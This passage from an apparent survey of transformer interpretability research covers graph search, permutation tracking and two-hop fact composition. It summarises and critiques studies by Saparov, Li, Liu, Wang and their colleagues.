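Here |*P*| is the length of the path to the goal, and the *S*ᵢ are the other paths from the start that share no later vertex with *P*. In the example, both paths have length 2, so the lookahead is 2. Without the edge 4→1, the lookahead would be 1, because a network could rule out 4 as a dead end after one step and choose 3 without knowing where 3 leads. A graph with a long path to the goal therefore has a small lookahead if all the wrong branches are short.

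The task is equivalent to finding a proof in a very simple logic, where each edge stands for a rule such as "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur". Saparov and colleagues also trained networks on sentences like this, and training went much the same way as it did with bare symbols.

The main network has six layers with one attention head each. It follows GPT-2's design, with some changes that make it easier to interpret. Each token and each position has a one-hot vector (a single 1 and otherwise zeros), and the network concatenates the two vectors instead of adding them. The stated hidden dimension is 16, but this can't be the full width, since one-hot vectors for 128 positions need 128 entries. The network also has no causal mask, so it avoids the tree network's difficulties with edge order, and any position can attend to the goal.

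### Three kinds of training data

Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating graphs with up to 41 vertices.

The naïve method puts the vertices in a row and gives each one between one and four random parents from those before it. It also picks the start and goal at random. Most of these graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and the frequency of larger values falls exponentially.

In star graphs, several chains of equal length lead away from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them.

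The balanced method first chooses a lookahead, with every value equally likely. It then builds a path of that length to the goal and adds wrong branches at least as long. Saparov and colleagues also remove clues that would make a search unnecessary. For instance, the start would otherwise be the only vertex without incoming edges, so they add a chain that leads into it. They also add vertices with several parents or children, because nearly every vertex would otherwise have exactly one incoming edge.

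Each network trained on 883 million graphs. The table shows their accuracy on new graphs. Each of the last five columns covers balanced graphs with a given lookahead.

| Trained on | Naïve | Star | 4 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve graphs | 99% | 81% | 93% | 26% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Star graphs | 65% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced graphs | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
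| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |

The 50% scores are no better than guessing. When the lookahead is 14 or more, a graph with 41 vertices has room for only one wrong branch of the required length, so a network that chooses between the two branches at random is right half the time.

The network trained on naïve graphs had very few chances to learn a deep search, which is not apparent from its 99% accuracy on similar graphs. A network trained on star graphs learns deep search but not how to handle vertices with several parents. Only training on the full balanced data led to at least 96% accuracy on every test. The range of lookaheads in training also matters. A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 was still 99% accurate at 13 and 96% at 14, but its accuracy fell to 84% at 15 and to chance at about 17.

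### Merging sets of reachable vertices

Saparov and colleagues propose that the position of each vertex stores a set of vertices connected to it. In every layer, the position attends to a vertex at the edge of its set and adds that vertex's set to its own:

*R*(*v*) becomes *R*(*v*) ∪ *R*(*u*), where *u* is already in *R*(*v*)

The set can contain the vertices that *v* leads to or those that lead to *v*. Take a path with its vertices numbered in order, 0→1→2→…→9, and follow the position of 9 as it collects the vertices that lead to it:

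| Layer | Position it reads | Set stored there | Set at 9 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8, 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |

Layer 3 can add two steps at once because the position of 7 has also accumulated its own predecessors in the earlier layers. In layer 4, the position of 9 can read the position of 5, which by then holds 1 to 5, so the set at the position of 9 reaches back eight edges. In general, a set can reach back 2^(*ℓ*−1) edges after layer *ℓ*. Six layers could therefore span 32 edges, more than enough for a lookahead of 20.

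This is a more parallel procedure than subpath merging in the tree network, because every vertex takes part in every layer.

The main balanced network seems to work backwards from the goal, as in the table. Saparov and colleagues examined 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9 and counted which vertices along the path copied from which. Most vertices copied from one step back in layers 1 and 2, two steps back in layer 3, and four steps back in layer 4, which are the distances that doubling requires.

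In the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, the direction of the merges was less consistent across layers. They ran mostly backwards in layers 1 and 4 but mostly forwards in layers 2 and 3. Saparov and colleagues suspect that this direction depends on the random starting weights. It could also depend on the training data, which differed between the two networks.

### Reconstructing the computation for one input

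To find such merges automatically, Saparov and colleagues reconstruct a computation graph, a diagram of which position passes what information to which other position. They do this separately for each input:

1. In the last layer, they change each attention weight at the final position, first to zero and then to a large value. They keep a weight as important if either change lowers the logit of the network's original prediction by more than 0.4. They try large values because some positions attend strongly to every position except one, and that exception can carry the information.
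2. They repeat this in the earlier layers. A weight is important there if changing it clearly alters an important weight in the last layer or lowers the logit by more than 0.4.
3. For every important weight, they look for the parts of the input that cause it. They replace one vertex's label with an unused one, or blank out one position number, and hold the earlier attention weights fixed. Then they check whether the change in the query or the key alone clearly affects the match between the two.
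4. Starting from layer 1, they check that each position could already have received the information its query or key depends on. If both positions pass, they treat the information as having moved from one to the other.
5. They discard every transfer that has no connection to the output.

In the example path, the position of 9 should attend to the position of 7 in layer 3 because both sets contain 7. Changing the label 7 in the query should therefore weaken the match, while changing the label 2 should make no difference.

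Saparov and colleagues count an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges carries information from every vertex on the correct path to the final position. They can build the graph without first guessing the algorithm, although they look specifically for merges in the final count. The method takes a lot of computation because six layers and 128 positions give about 98,000 attention weights per input. The computation also grows with the number of labels and positions to change.

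### How much the merges explain

The next table shows the share of inputs explained, with the network's accuracy at the same lookahead in brackets. Each share comes from 100 new graphs.

| Trained on | 1 | 5 | 12 | 16 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced graphs | 99% (100%) | 98% (100%) | 97% (99%) | 98% (99%) | 92% (98%) |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 76% (100%) | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 92% (67%) | 84% (50%) |
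| Naïve graphs | 100% (99%) | 88% (26%) | 59% (40%) | 45% (50%) | 67% (52%) |
| Nothing (random weights) | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the main network, the share is between 92% and 99% at every lookahead from 1 to 19. For an untrained network it is almost zero, so the method doesn't simply find merges everywhere.

The other rows are a problem for the interpretation. At a lookahead of 5, the method explains 88% of inputs for the network trained on naïve graphs, although that network is right only 26% of the time. For the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, the method explains 84% of inputs at a lookahead of 19, where the network is guessing. The merges can evidently be present without producing the right answer. One likely reason is that the criterion follows only the correct path. Information about the wrong branches may also reach the final position, and the network still has to pick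 the right child of the start vertex.

An untrained network is also a weak control, because its attention has no learned structure. A trained network that fails the task is a stronger control, and the criterion is not very selective when tested against one.

The evidence is still better than attention patterns alone, because the method keeps only weights that affect the prediction when altered, directly or through later attention. A useful further test would be to disable every transfer outside the reconstructed graph and check whether the network still answers correctly. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

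Saparov and colleagues also counted how many merges were maximal, meaning they joined the largest sets available in that layer. For the main network, the share on balanced graphs was between 69% and 86%. They say training did not push the networks toward a higher share, since six layers are more than these graphs require. They think this is why training on lookaheads up to 12 did not generalize to much longer ones. That may be part of the explanation, but at a lookahead of 19, 78% of merges were maximal in the network with the restricted training and 86% in the main network, a small gap compared with the difference in accuracy.

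### Larger graphs, larger networks and written-out search

Saparov and colleagues then trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of different maximum sizes, up to 50 vertices, with 14 random starts for each size. The share of networks that had learned their training data after 236 million examples fell towards zero as the maximum graph size increased.

Depth is unlikely to be the obstacle, because two branches of equal length in a graph with 50 vertices can have at most 24 edges each, and Ma and Sojoudi's construction covers 33 edges with eight layers if the vectors are wide enough. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training, since the successful network for 41 vertices saw nearly four times as many examples.

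More parameters did not help either. Saparov and colleagues trained networks with 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters on graphs of up to 31 vertices, using four random starts per size. The larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but the number of examples needed to get past it and solve the task had no clear relation to size. The results were the same with a causal mask and a more modern position encoding.

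Their last experiments let the network write out its search. In one version, the input includes the vertices that a depth-first search has visited so far, and the network predicts the next one. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but learning was again harder on larger graphs. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation.

In another version, the network first selects a visited vertex that still has an unvisited child, then outputs such a child. Saparov and colleagues found that it did the first step well but did poorly at the second in large graphs. This is surprising because the second step takes only a lookup and a check against the list of visited vertices. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer construction for depth-first search performs both operations, so the difficulty must be in learning the step.

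### Does scale help?

Saparov and colleagues infer from these experiments that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training, though they allow that much larger networks might acquire the ability. Their conclusion is strong given that they tested networks with at most 60 million parameters. The results are better evidence about one training method than about transformers in general, and later studies have mostly changed the training.

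*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) studies star graphs, on which standard language models had done no better than guessing among the arms. The model must write out the whole arm that ends in the goal. During training, it receives the correct earlier vertices as input, so it can find every vertex after the first with a single lookup. Only the first vertex requires a search, and one hard prediction per example is apparently too little to learn from.

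Frydenlund hid or replaced some of the earlier vertices during training. The model then had to bridge gaps of several edges, so it practised on smaller versions of the full search, and it learned the task. Training it to predict several future vertices at once also worked. Listing each arm's edges in order, interleaved with other arms' edges, worked too, which suggests that the causal mask causes some of the difficulty. In the tree puzzle, forks along the path already provide searches of different lengths. Balanced graphs may help for a similar reason, since their lookaheads range from easy to hard. Frydenlund's methods still became less reliable with more or longer arms, and Frydenlund agrees with Saparov and colleagues that larger graphs are harder to learn.

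Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, give a more precise account of how training data can lead a network astray. Their networks receive an undirected graph as a table *A* (with a 1 for every pair of neighbours and for every vertex with itself) and have to say which vertices are connected. In a simplified transformer, an attention layer multiplies its input by itself three times, so it can turn *A* into *A*³, which connects vertices up to three steps apart. The next layer can cube that result. With *L* layers and non-negative weights, the limit is exactly

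3^*L*

steps. The same weights can also implement a shortcut that predicts a connection whenever both vertices have many neighbours. Ye and colleagues prove that the training data decide between the two methods. If a graph contains connected vertices more than 3^*L* steps apart, the network cannot find the connection by multiplying tables, and only the shortcut reduces the error. Too many such graphs therefore strengthen the shortcut.

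Their experiments match this. A standard two-layer transformer was almost perfect on random graphs with 20 vertices but failed on almost every graph made of two separate ten-vertex chains. The longest distance in those chains is nine steps, which is the limit for two layers. When Ye and colleagues removed graphs beyond that limit from the training data, the same kind of network generalised to the chains. Networks trained only on much easier graphs, with no distances near the limit, failed at those distances, rather like the network trained on lookaheads up to 12.

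This shows that a failure to generalise can come from the data even when the network has enough layers. But it doesn't explain why balanced graphs become hard to learn as they grow, since eight layers were already enough to search them.

Saparov and colleagues suggested that a curriculum, which starts with easy examples, might help. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a curriculum can help in an idealised setting where an agent explores a tree it cannot see in advance. Training on trees of depth 1 is not enough, because the agent often fails to go back up from a vertex below the root after trying all its children. A second stage on trees of depth 2 corrects this, and the agent can then search deeper trees. The proof covers step-by-step search, so it does not apply to search inside a single forward pass.

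Much larger models that write out their reasoning can handle harder searches than the small networks, but their accuracy has shown a similar decline. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) applies the lookahead measure to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and to OpenAI's 4o, o3-mini and o3. The reasoning models R1 and o3-mini handled larger lookaheads than the ordinary language models before their accuracy dropped, and the study found that running out of tokens did not cause the drop. Accuracy also fell on long chains without forks, where every step is a single lookup. All five models have since been superseded, so these results don't show where current models would fail.

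## Tracking a sequence of permutations

Tracking a sequence of permutations is like following a shell game in which one player rearranges the cups many times and the other has to say where each cup ends up. The task has none of the forks that make graph search difficult, but every rearrangement matters because changing a single one changes the final order.

In the version for transformers, each token stands for a permutation, a particular way of rearranging the objects, and the network has to output the resulting order. The network doesn't have to simulate the steps one at a time, because combining permutations is associative. If *ab* means *a* followed by *b*, then (*ab*)*c* equals *a*(*bc*). The network can therefore work out what steps 5 and 6 do together without knowing the order of the objects after step 4.

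### Eight permutations in three rounds

The example starts with three objects in the order ABC. The table shows each permutation as the order it produces from ABC. In each round, neighbouring blocks combine, and the result goes to the last row of the new block.

| Step | Instruction | Alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two | BAC | | | |
| 2 | Swap the last two | ACB | BCA | | |
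| 3 | Move the last to the front | CAB | | | |
| 4 | Swap the first and last | CBA | BAC | CBA | |
| 5 | Swap the first two | BAC | | | |
| 6 | Move the last to the front | CAB | CBA | | |
| 7 | Swap the last two | ACB | | | |
| 8 | Swap the first two | BAC | CAB | ACB | CAB |

Steps 3 and 4 turn ABC into CAB and then BAC, so together they only swap the first two objects. Round 2 applies this swap to BCA, the result of steps 1 and 2, and gets CBA. Meanwhile, steps 5 to 8 reduce to a swap of the last two objects. Round 3 applies that swap to CBA and gets CAB, the same result as carrying out all eight steps in order.

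In a transformer, every position can do this for the steps that lead up to it. Let *P*(*t*, *ℓ*) be the combined permutation at position *t* after *ℓ* rounds. Then

*P*(*t*, *ℓ*) = *P*(*t* − 2^(*ℓ*−1), *ℓ* − 1) · *P*(*t*, *ℓ* − 1)

and each position covers its last 2^*ℓ* steps, or all the steps so far if there are fewer. This is the same doubling as with chains of symbols, but the network finds the neighbouring block by its position rather than by a shared symbol. Seven rounds are enough for 100 steps.

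### Shortcuts to automata

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out what this kind of grouping allows a transformer to do. They studied finite automata, which have a limited number of states and a fixed rule for how each input symbol changes the state:

*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, *σ*ₜ)

In the shell game, the states are the possible orders and the symbols are the permutations. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps. They proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

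Transformers can simulate some automata with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. One layer is enough to tell whether someone has flipped a switch an odd or even number of times. An attention head counts the flips by spreading its weight over all earlier positions, and the MLP determines whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues extended this to all solvable automata, their term for automata that break down into counters of this kind and simple memory cells. The automaton that tracks permutations of three objects is solvable, but the one for five objects is not, and no fixed number of layers can simulate it at every input length unless TC⁰ equals the class NC¹, which most complexity theorists doubt.

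Liu and colleagues then trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including permutations of five objects, they obtained a network with over 99% accuracy on new sequences. Even 16 layers are too few to process 100 symbols at one step per layer, so these networks must have found some kind of shortcut. The accuracies are the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable, so the results show that training can find a shortcut but not that it usually does. Liu and colleagues looked at a few attention patterns but did not claim to know which shortcuts most of the networks used.

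The shortcuts generalized poorly. On the odd-or-even task, accuracy fell when the share of flips differed from that in training. Liu and colleagues suspected that the network counts the flips and then fails on counts that were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Varying the position numbers during training reduced this drop but did not eliminate it.

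An LSTM, an older type of network that updates its state one symbol at a time, made no errors on the same tests. A transformer also remained accurate when it wrote out each state and had a built-in bias toward recent tokens. State-space models, a newer alternative to transformers, also process their input in order, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that they are limited to TC⁰, as transformers are.

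### Four algorithms and their signatures

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) provides the most detailed look inside networks trained on permutations. Most of its experiments start from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model trained on ordinary text, and train it further on permutations of three or five objects. The model has to give the order of the objects after each permutation in a sequence. There are 6 permutations of three objects and 120 of five. For each case, Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations and kept a tenth for analysis.

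Of the four candidate algorithms, the sequential one would apply one more permutation in each layer. A 12-layer network using it could compute the order through at most the first 13 steps, so this algorithm alone can't explain good accuracy at step 100.

A parallel network would need the same few layers for any length. Li and colleagues describe such a method for three objects. Any permutation of three objects amounts to zero, one or two rotations (moving the last object to the front), followed by at most one swap of the first two. Step 2 in the table, for instance, is one rotation and a swap. An odd number of swaps reverses the effect of later rotations, so the network needs only the number of swaps, modulo 2, and the number of rotations, modulo 3, with a minus sign for the reversed ones. The eight steps contain six swaps, and their rotations add up to

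0 − 1 + 1 + 2 − 0 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 4

This leaves no swap and one rotation, which turns ABC into CAB.

An associative network would combine neighbouring blocks, as in the table. The fourth algorithm, the parity-associative one, first uses parity to narrow down the answer. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of two-object swaps to produce, and even otherwise. The result of a sequence is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations. Six of the eight steps above are odd, so the result must be even, which leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB. The network then combines blocks to determine which of the three is correct. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for solving the task this way.

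Each algorithm predicts a different pattern for linear probes and activation patching:

| Algorithm | Orders a probe can read after layer *ℓ* | Parities a probe can read | Positions the patch has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | About the first *ℓ* | No earlier than the order | One more per layer |
| Parallel | All within a few layers | All within a few layers | Only the first, and later all of them |
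| Associative | About the first 2^*ℓ* | No earlier than the order | Twice as many per layer |
| Parity-associative | About the first 2^*ℓ* | All within a few layers | Twice as many per layer, but with only a partial effect after the parity step |

In their patching experiments, Li and colleagues used pairs of sequences that differ only in their first permutation and patched all positions up to a certain point. If a network worked exactly like the eight-step table, the influence of step 1 on the final answer would pass through position 2 after round 1, position 4 after round 2 and position 8 after round 3. A patch made after a given round would have to include that round's position, so its minimum length would double with every layer.

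A parity-associative network should look the same if both sequences have the same parity. If the parities differ, the final position receives the parity in an early layer. Patching earlier positions in a later layer can't correct it, so the network should output an order with the wrong parity.

### Two solutions to the same task

Each trained network showed either the associative pattern or the parity-associative pattern. Both patterns appeared with three objects and with five, sometimes in networks that differed only in the order of their training data. Li and colleagues found no network that matched the sequential or the parallel pattern.

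The probes and the patches always put a network in the same group. In the parity-associative networks, a probe could read the parity in early layers, long before it could read the order. For three objects, a probe for the order gave the correct answer a probability of about one third after the second layer, as expected if the network represented only the parity at that point. In the associative networks, no linear probe could read the parity before the last layer, and in some networks the parity was unreadable even there. The patching results also split as predicted, with late patches in parity-associative networks leading to answers with the wrong parity.

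The attention heads give further evidence of this division. Li and colleagues gave each head a parity score, the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. The table shows the three highest scores in each kind of network.

| Objects | Parity-associative | Associative |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 90.1%, 86.4%, 67.1% | 3.3%, 3.0%, 2.0% |
| Five | 83.6%, 80.6%, 50.3% | 5.9%, 3.8%, 3.2% |

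Some of these heads cover only part of the input. One responds to odd permutations in the middle of the sequence and another to those near the end, so the network presumably has to combine their counts.

This is good evidence for two kinds of solution, but it doesn't fully establish either algorithm. Li and colleagues call the patterns necessary but not sufficient. A closer test of the associative algorithm would replace one block of steps with another that has the same overall effect. In the eight-step example, steps 1 to 4 together swap the first and last objects, so after round 2, the vector at position 4 should be interchangeable with one from any other four steps that together do the same.

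The doubling is probably not exact either. Li and colleagues found a tree with redundant and crossing branches in the attention patterns of an associative network, and they suspect it is several overlaid trees. Ideal associative composition needs one extra layer to double the sequence length, while Merrill and Sabharwal's networks needed far more for permutations of five objects.

The second stage of the parity-associative algorithm is even less clear. For three objects, the vectors of the six possible orders form a triangular prism. One direction separates even orders from odd ones, and the other two separate the orders into three pairs. The pairings vary between networks. For five objects, Li and colleagues found a parity direction and four clusters that depend mainly on the position of the first object. Together, these are far from enough to distinguish the 120 possible orders.

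Combining blocks is also more complicated once the parity is separate. With three objects, the rotations in a block count forwards or backwards depending on the parity of the block before it, so the network has to use the parity every time it combines two blocks. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks use a brittle mechanism for this, which may involve memorisation.

### Longer sequences

Both kinds of network were nearly perfect up to about the length they had trained on, so accuracy at that length could not distinguish them. Accuracy dropped steeply on longer sequences, and Li and colleagues recorded the length at which it fell below 98%, separately for the order and for its parity. The two lengths were the same in associative networks, but in parity-associative networks the parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the order did. The associative networks also generalized better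 to longer sequences overall.

Parity lasted longer, even though the odd-or-even networks of Liu and colleagues failed easily, possibly because a somewhat longer sequence does not require unfamiliar counts. A random sequence of 120 permutations contains about 60 odd ones, and sequences of 100 sometimes contain that many too.

A small experiment with GPT-2 shows the difference in generalisation more directly. Li and colleagues trained five networks on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then on the first 25, the first 50 and finally all 100. After training on 25, all five were perfect at that length. Two, which turned out to be associative, also handled 50 permutations without further training. The other three were parity-associative and did not.

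### What decides which solution a network learns

The two kinds of network also learn differently: a parity-associative network first learns to get the parity right over the full 100 steps and only then learns the order, while an associative network improves on both together and tends to finish sooner. Which solution a network learns depends more on its architecture and starting weights than on its size. GPT-2 networks split about evenly between the two, whether or not they were pretrained on language. Pythia networks mostly became associative if they were pretrained on ordinary text and parity-associative if they started from random weights.

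Li and colleagues could also make a network learn the parity-associative algorithm by first training it to predict only the parity. This worked even for a pretrained Pythia model that would otherwise have learned the associative algorithm. Adding a penalty for not representing parity in an early layer had the same effect.

Randomly initialised networks all became associative when they were first trained to predict the next token in documents of permutation tokens, where some tokens tended to occur together, as words do in texts on the same topic. Documents with uniformly random tokens made no difference, so the statistical structure seems to matter, but it is unclear why it favours this solution.

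In the comparisons of architectures and training tasks, Li and colleagues sorted the networks by their errors on different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without repeating the full internal analysis. The proportions therefore depend on how reliably these errors indicate the mechanism. The errors are informative only because they could be compared with an earlier internal analysis. If a network still gets the parity right at lengths where it gets the order wrong, this suggests that it handles the two separately, but doesn't show that it does the rest of the calculation by combining blocks.

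For each network, the tests agree on one of the four candidates, but which one varies between training runs. This ambiguity differs from the one Méloux and colleagues found with XOR, where many explanations fitted a single network. A circuit study of a single network would have found only one of the two solutions and could easily have presented it as the way transformers track permutations.

### Why parity is an attractive first step

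Two theoretical studies from 2026 suggest why networks might start with parity. *Ceiling of a Task* considers a shallow circuit that computes an easy part of the answer and guesses the rest. For five objects, the easy part is parity, and knowing it narrows the 120 possible orders to 60. A guess is then right one time in 60 instead of one in 120.

The even permutations of five objects, known as A₅, all have the same parity. Computing parity therefore does not narrow down the result, and the parity-associative solution would be useless for a network trained only on A₅. Liu and colleagues also obtained accurate networks for A₅, so training can evidently find a solution that does not start by computing parity.

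In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove that two-layer networks with very small starting weights learn such tasks one component at a time. These components are the group's irreducible representations, the basic parts of its mathematical structure, and parity is one of the simplest. The order in which the network learns them depends on how the input encodes the permutations. This stepwise learning resembles the two training phases of the parity-associative networks, but the proof does not cover transformers or explain why some networks learn parity and order together.

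### Permutations and other kinds of state

The usual argument for studying permutations of five objects is that any problem in NC¹, including the simulation of any finite automaton, can be converted into one about them. But a network that can track permutations may use a different mechanism for other tasks, and Li and colleagues leave open whether it does.

Much everyday state tracking is easier than tracking permutations. If a program sets a variable to 3, the variable's earlier values no longer matter, and a model can look up the latest assignment. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) puts problems that involve only such overwriting in a simpler class than permutations, where no step erases the effect of an earlier one. Unlike in a permutation problem, the state in ordinary text can also make some continuations more likely without determining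 a single correct one. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) gives the example of a story in which a book ends up with Mary.

In these experiments, the network also receives the correct order after every step of training examples, which is unusually detailed feedback. Liu and colleagues found that transformers could fail to learn the five-object task when they saw only some of these intermediate orders. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports a similar problem with permutations written as Python sessions that shuffle variables and occasionally print them. Transformers learned this task only if the sessions printed the variables often.

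Li and colleagues also tried a version in plain English, with instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3." Pythia again seemed to combine blocks, but the model with earlier language training looked parity-associative and the one without it looked more associative, the reverse of the tendency with permutation tokens. They trained both models specifically for this task. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, which examines more realistic descriptions of changing situations, reports that language models collect the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than building up the state step by step across tokens or layers.

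## Combining two memorised facts

In the path-finding and chain tasks, the input lists every edge the network needs. To answer "In what year was Barack's wife born?", the network must instead recall two facts from its weights, that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. The question never mentions Michelle. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) call this unstated middle term the bridge entity. They trained small transformers on artificial facts to test whether a network can learn to do both lookups in one forward pass.

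### The composition task

An atomic fact consists of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, each with its own token. There are 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Every entity has 20 of these relations, each of which leads to a random entity, so there are 40,000 atomic facts. A two-hop question gives the head entity *h* and two relations, and the network has to output the tail entity *t*:

(*h*, *r*₁) → *b* and (*b*, *r*₂) → *t*, therefore (*h*, *r*₁, *r*₂) → *t*

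The network follows GPT-2's design, with eight layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors with 768 entries.

Wang and colleagues split the atomic facts into practised facts (95%) and isolated facts (the other 2,000). They train on all of these, plus the answers to many two-hop questions, which they call inferred facts. The inferred facts in training combine only practised facts, so isolated facts appear only on their own. One test uses new combinations of practised facts, and another uses combinations of two isolated facts.

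### Grokking

With 7.2 inferred facts per practised fact, the network had learned over 99% of its training data after about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but it kept improving and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this late jump from memorisation to generalisation grokking. Accuracy on isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

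The jump came sooner when the ratio of inferred to atomic facts was higher. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Each practised fact can be followed by only about 19 others, so this is an extreme case in which the training data already contained nearly every combination. Increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio did not reduce the number of passes through the training data needed before the jump. Earlier research attributed grokking to a critical amount of data, but the mix of data seems to matter more here.

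Wang and colleagues explain the jump by comparing how much each solution has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, a network that memorises everything must store 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 inferred facts. A network that does two lookups must store at most two copies of the atomic facts, or 80,000 facts. Training includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that needs less storage. Stronger weight decay made grokking faster, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the number of facts is only a rough measure of a solution's complexity.

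### The composition circuit

After grokking, the network answers the example question in two stages:

| | Position of "Barack" | Position of "wife" | Position of "born in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Barack | wife | born in |
| After layer 5 | not needed | Michelle | born in |
| After layer 8 | not needed | not needed | 1964 |

To complete "Barack's wife was born in" with a year, the lower layers look up Barack's wife, Michelle, and store the result at the position of the first relation, "wife". Meanwhile, the final position retains the second relation, "born in". The upper layers then use Michelle and "born in" to look up the year.

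Wang and colleagues found this circuit using the logit lens and activation patching. They counted how often each patch changed the predicted token over 300 training questions, then removed weak connections, leaving the states in the table.

At the start of grokking, the logit lens already showed Michelle at the position of "wife", but replacing the vector there had little effect on the answer. The effect grew during grokking, and "born in" became easier to read at the final position after layer 5. This suggests that the second lookup formed late and that the network had previously mapped the three input tokens directly to a memorised answer.

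The causal mask helps explain why Michelle is present early. The position of "wife" cannot read "born in", so its vector is the same as for the atomic fact, and training on that fact requires the network to output Michelle from this position. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out this overlap in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*. In their eight-layer network, the logit lens could read the bridge entity after layer 5 in 92.1% of cases while the network was still only memorising.

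Another experiment used a form of interchange intervention, in which the vector at the first relation's position in one question is inserted into an unrelated question. Suppose the vector comes from "Barack, wife, born in" and goes into "Alice, teacher, lives in". If it represents Michelle, the network should output where Michelle lives, which is not the answer to either question. The test succeeded mainly at the first relation's position in the middle layers, and almost never before the network had started to generalise. This is strong evidence that the network uses the bridge entity as an intermediate result.

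During training, the vectors for the same bridge entity in different questions also became more similar, and accuracy rose with this similarity. Ye and colleagues consider the similarity necessary for generalisation, though the evidence is correlational. They don't consider it sufficient, because in larger networks and on three-hop questions it appeared well before the networks answered correctly.

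### Why isolated facts fail

The lower layers must find Michelle from Barack, and the upper layers must find 1964 from Michelle. Each layer has its own weights, so the second lookup can't use a fact stored only in the lower layers, and a fact needed for both lookups must be stored twice. According to Wang and colleagues, training puts a copy in the upper layers only if the fact occurs as the second step of a training question, so isolated facts are never stored there.

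This explanation predicts that an isolated fact should still work as the first step, and Ye and colleagues found that it does. Their network eventually answered questions with an isolated first fact and a practised second one, but not the other way round. In a narrower test, they removed certain facts from the second step of all training questions but kept them in other roles. The network then failed only on new questions that needed those facts as the second step. This result closely fits the idea that the second step needs its own copy of a fact.

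The first step transferred when 20% of the facts were isolated, but not when 50% or 70% were. Ye and colleagues call the success illusory because the network achieves it by moving the vectors from isolated facts closer to those it has already formed for practised ones. That seems too harsh, since a two-step method has to recognise the same bridge entity whichever fact led to it.

Studies also differ on when the bridge entity appears. Wang and colleagues could read it after layer 5, even for isolated facts. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained another eight-layer network on the same kind of data and found it only from about layer 7. In their network, the bridge entity may therefore appear too late for a second lookup, even if the upper layers had a copy of the second fact.

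### Comparison needs only one copy

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare two entities, for instance by age. The data contain 1,000 entities, each with 20 attributes that take one of 20 ordered values. The input is an attribute and two entities, and the output is a label such as "younger", "contemporary" or "older". This time 10% of the atomic facts were isolated. The network again generalised only through grokking, but it also learned to compare entities whose values were isolated facts.

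The circuit explains the difference. By layer 5, the network has looked up the two entities' values independently and stored each at its entity's position. The upper layers compare the values and choose among the three possible labels, which the network has prepared at the attribute's position. Because both lookups happen in the lower layers, the network needs only one copy of each fact and can access an isolated fact as easily as any other.

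In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left the isolated facts out of training. They trained the network only on some comparisons between entities with known values and entities with unknown ones. It was then right 99.3% of the time when comparing two entities with unknown values, against 33.3% for guessing. It had inferred most of the missing values during training. For example, someone older than a person at level 7 and younger than one at level 9 must be at level 8.

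### Using the same layers twice

One remedy for a fact missing from the upper layers is to give those layers the same weights as the lower ones. Wang and colleagues made layers 5 to 8 share the weights of layers 1 to 4, and the network then learned to combine isolated facts too, though much later than practised ones.

Kohli and colleagues tested this more thoroughly with looped transformers, which feed the output of a block of layers back into the same block. A four-layer block run once failed on isolated facts, and so did a network with eight separate layers. The four-layer block succeeded after about 7,000 epochs of training when run twice, and after about 2,000 when run four times. Running the block twice takes as much computation as running the eight-layer network, so its success is good evidence that the shared weights made the difference, not just the extra computation.

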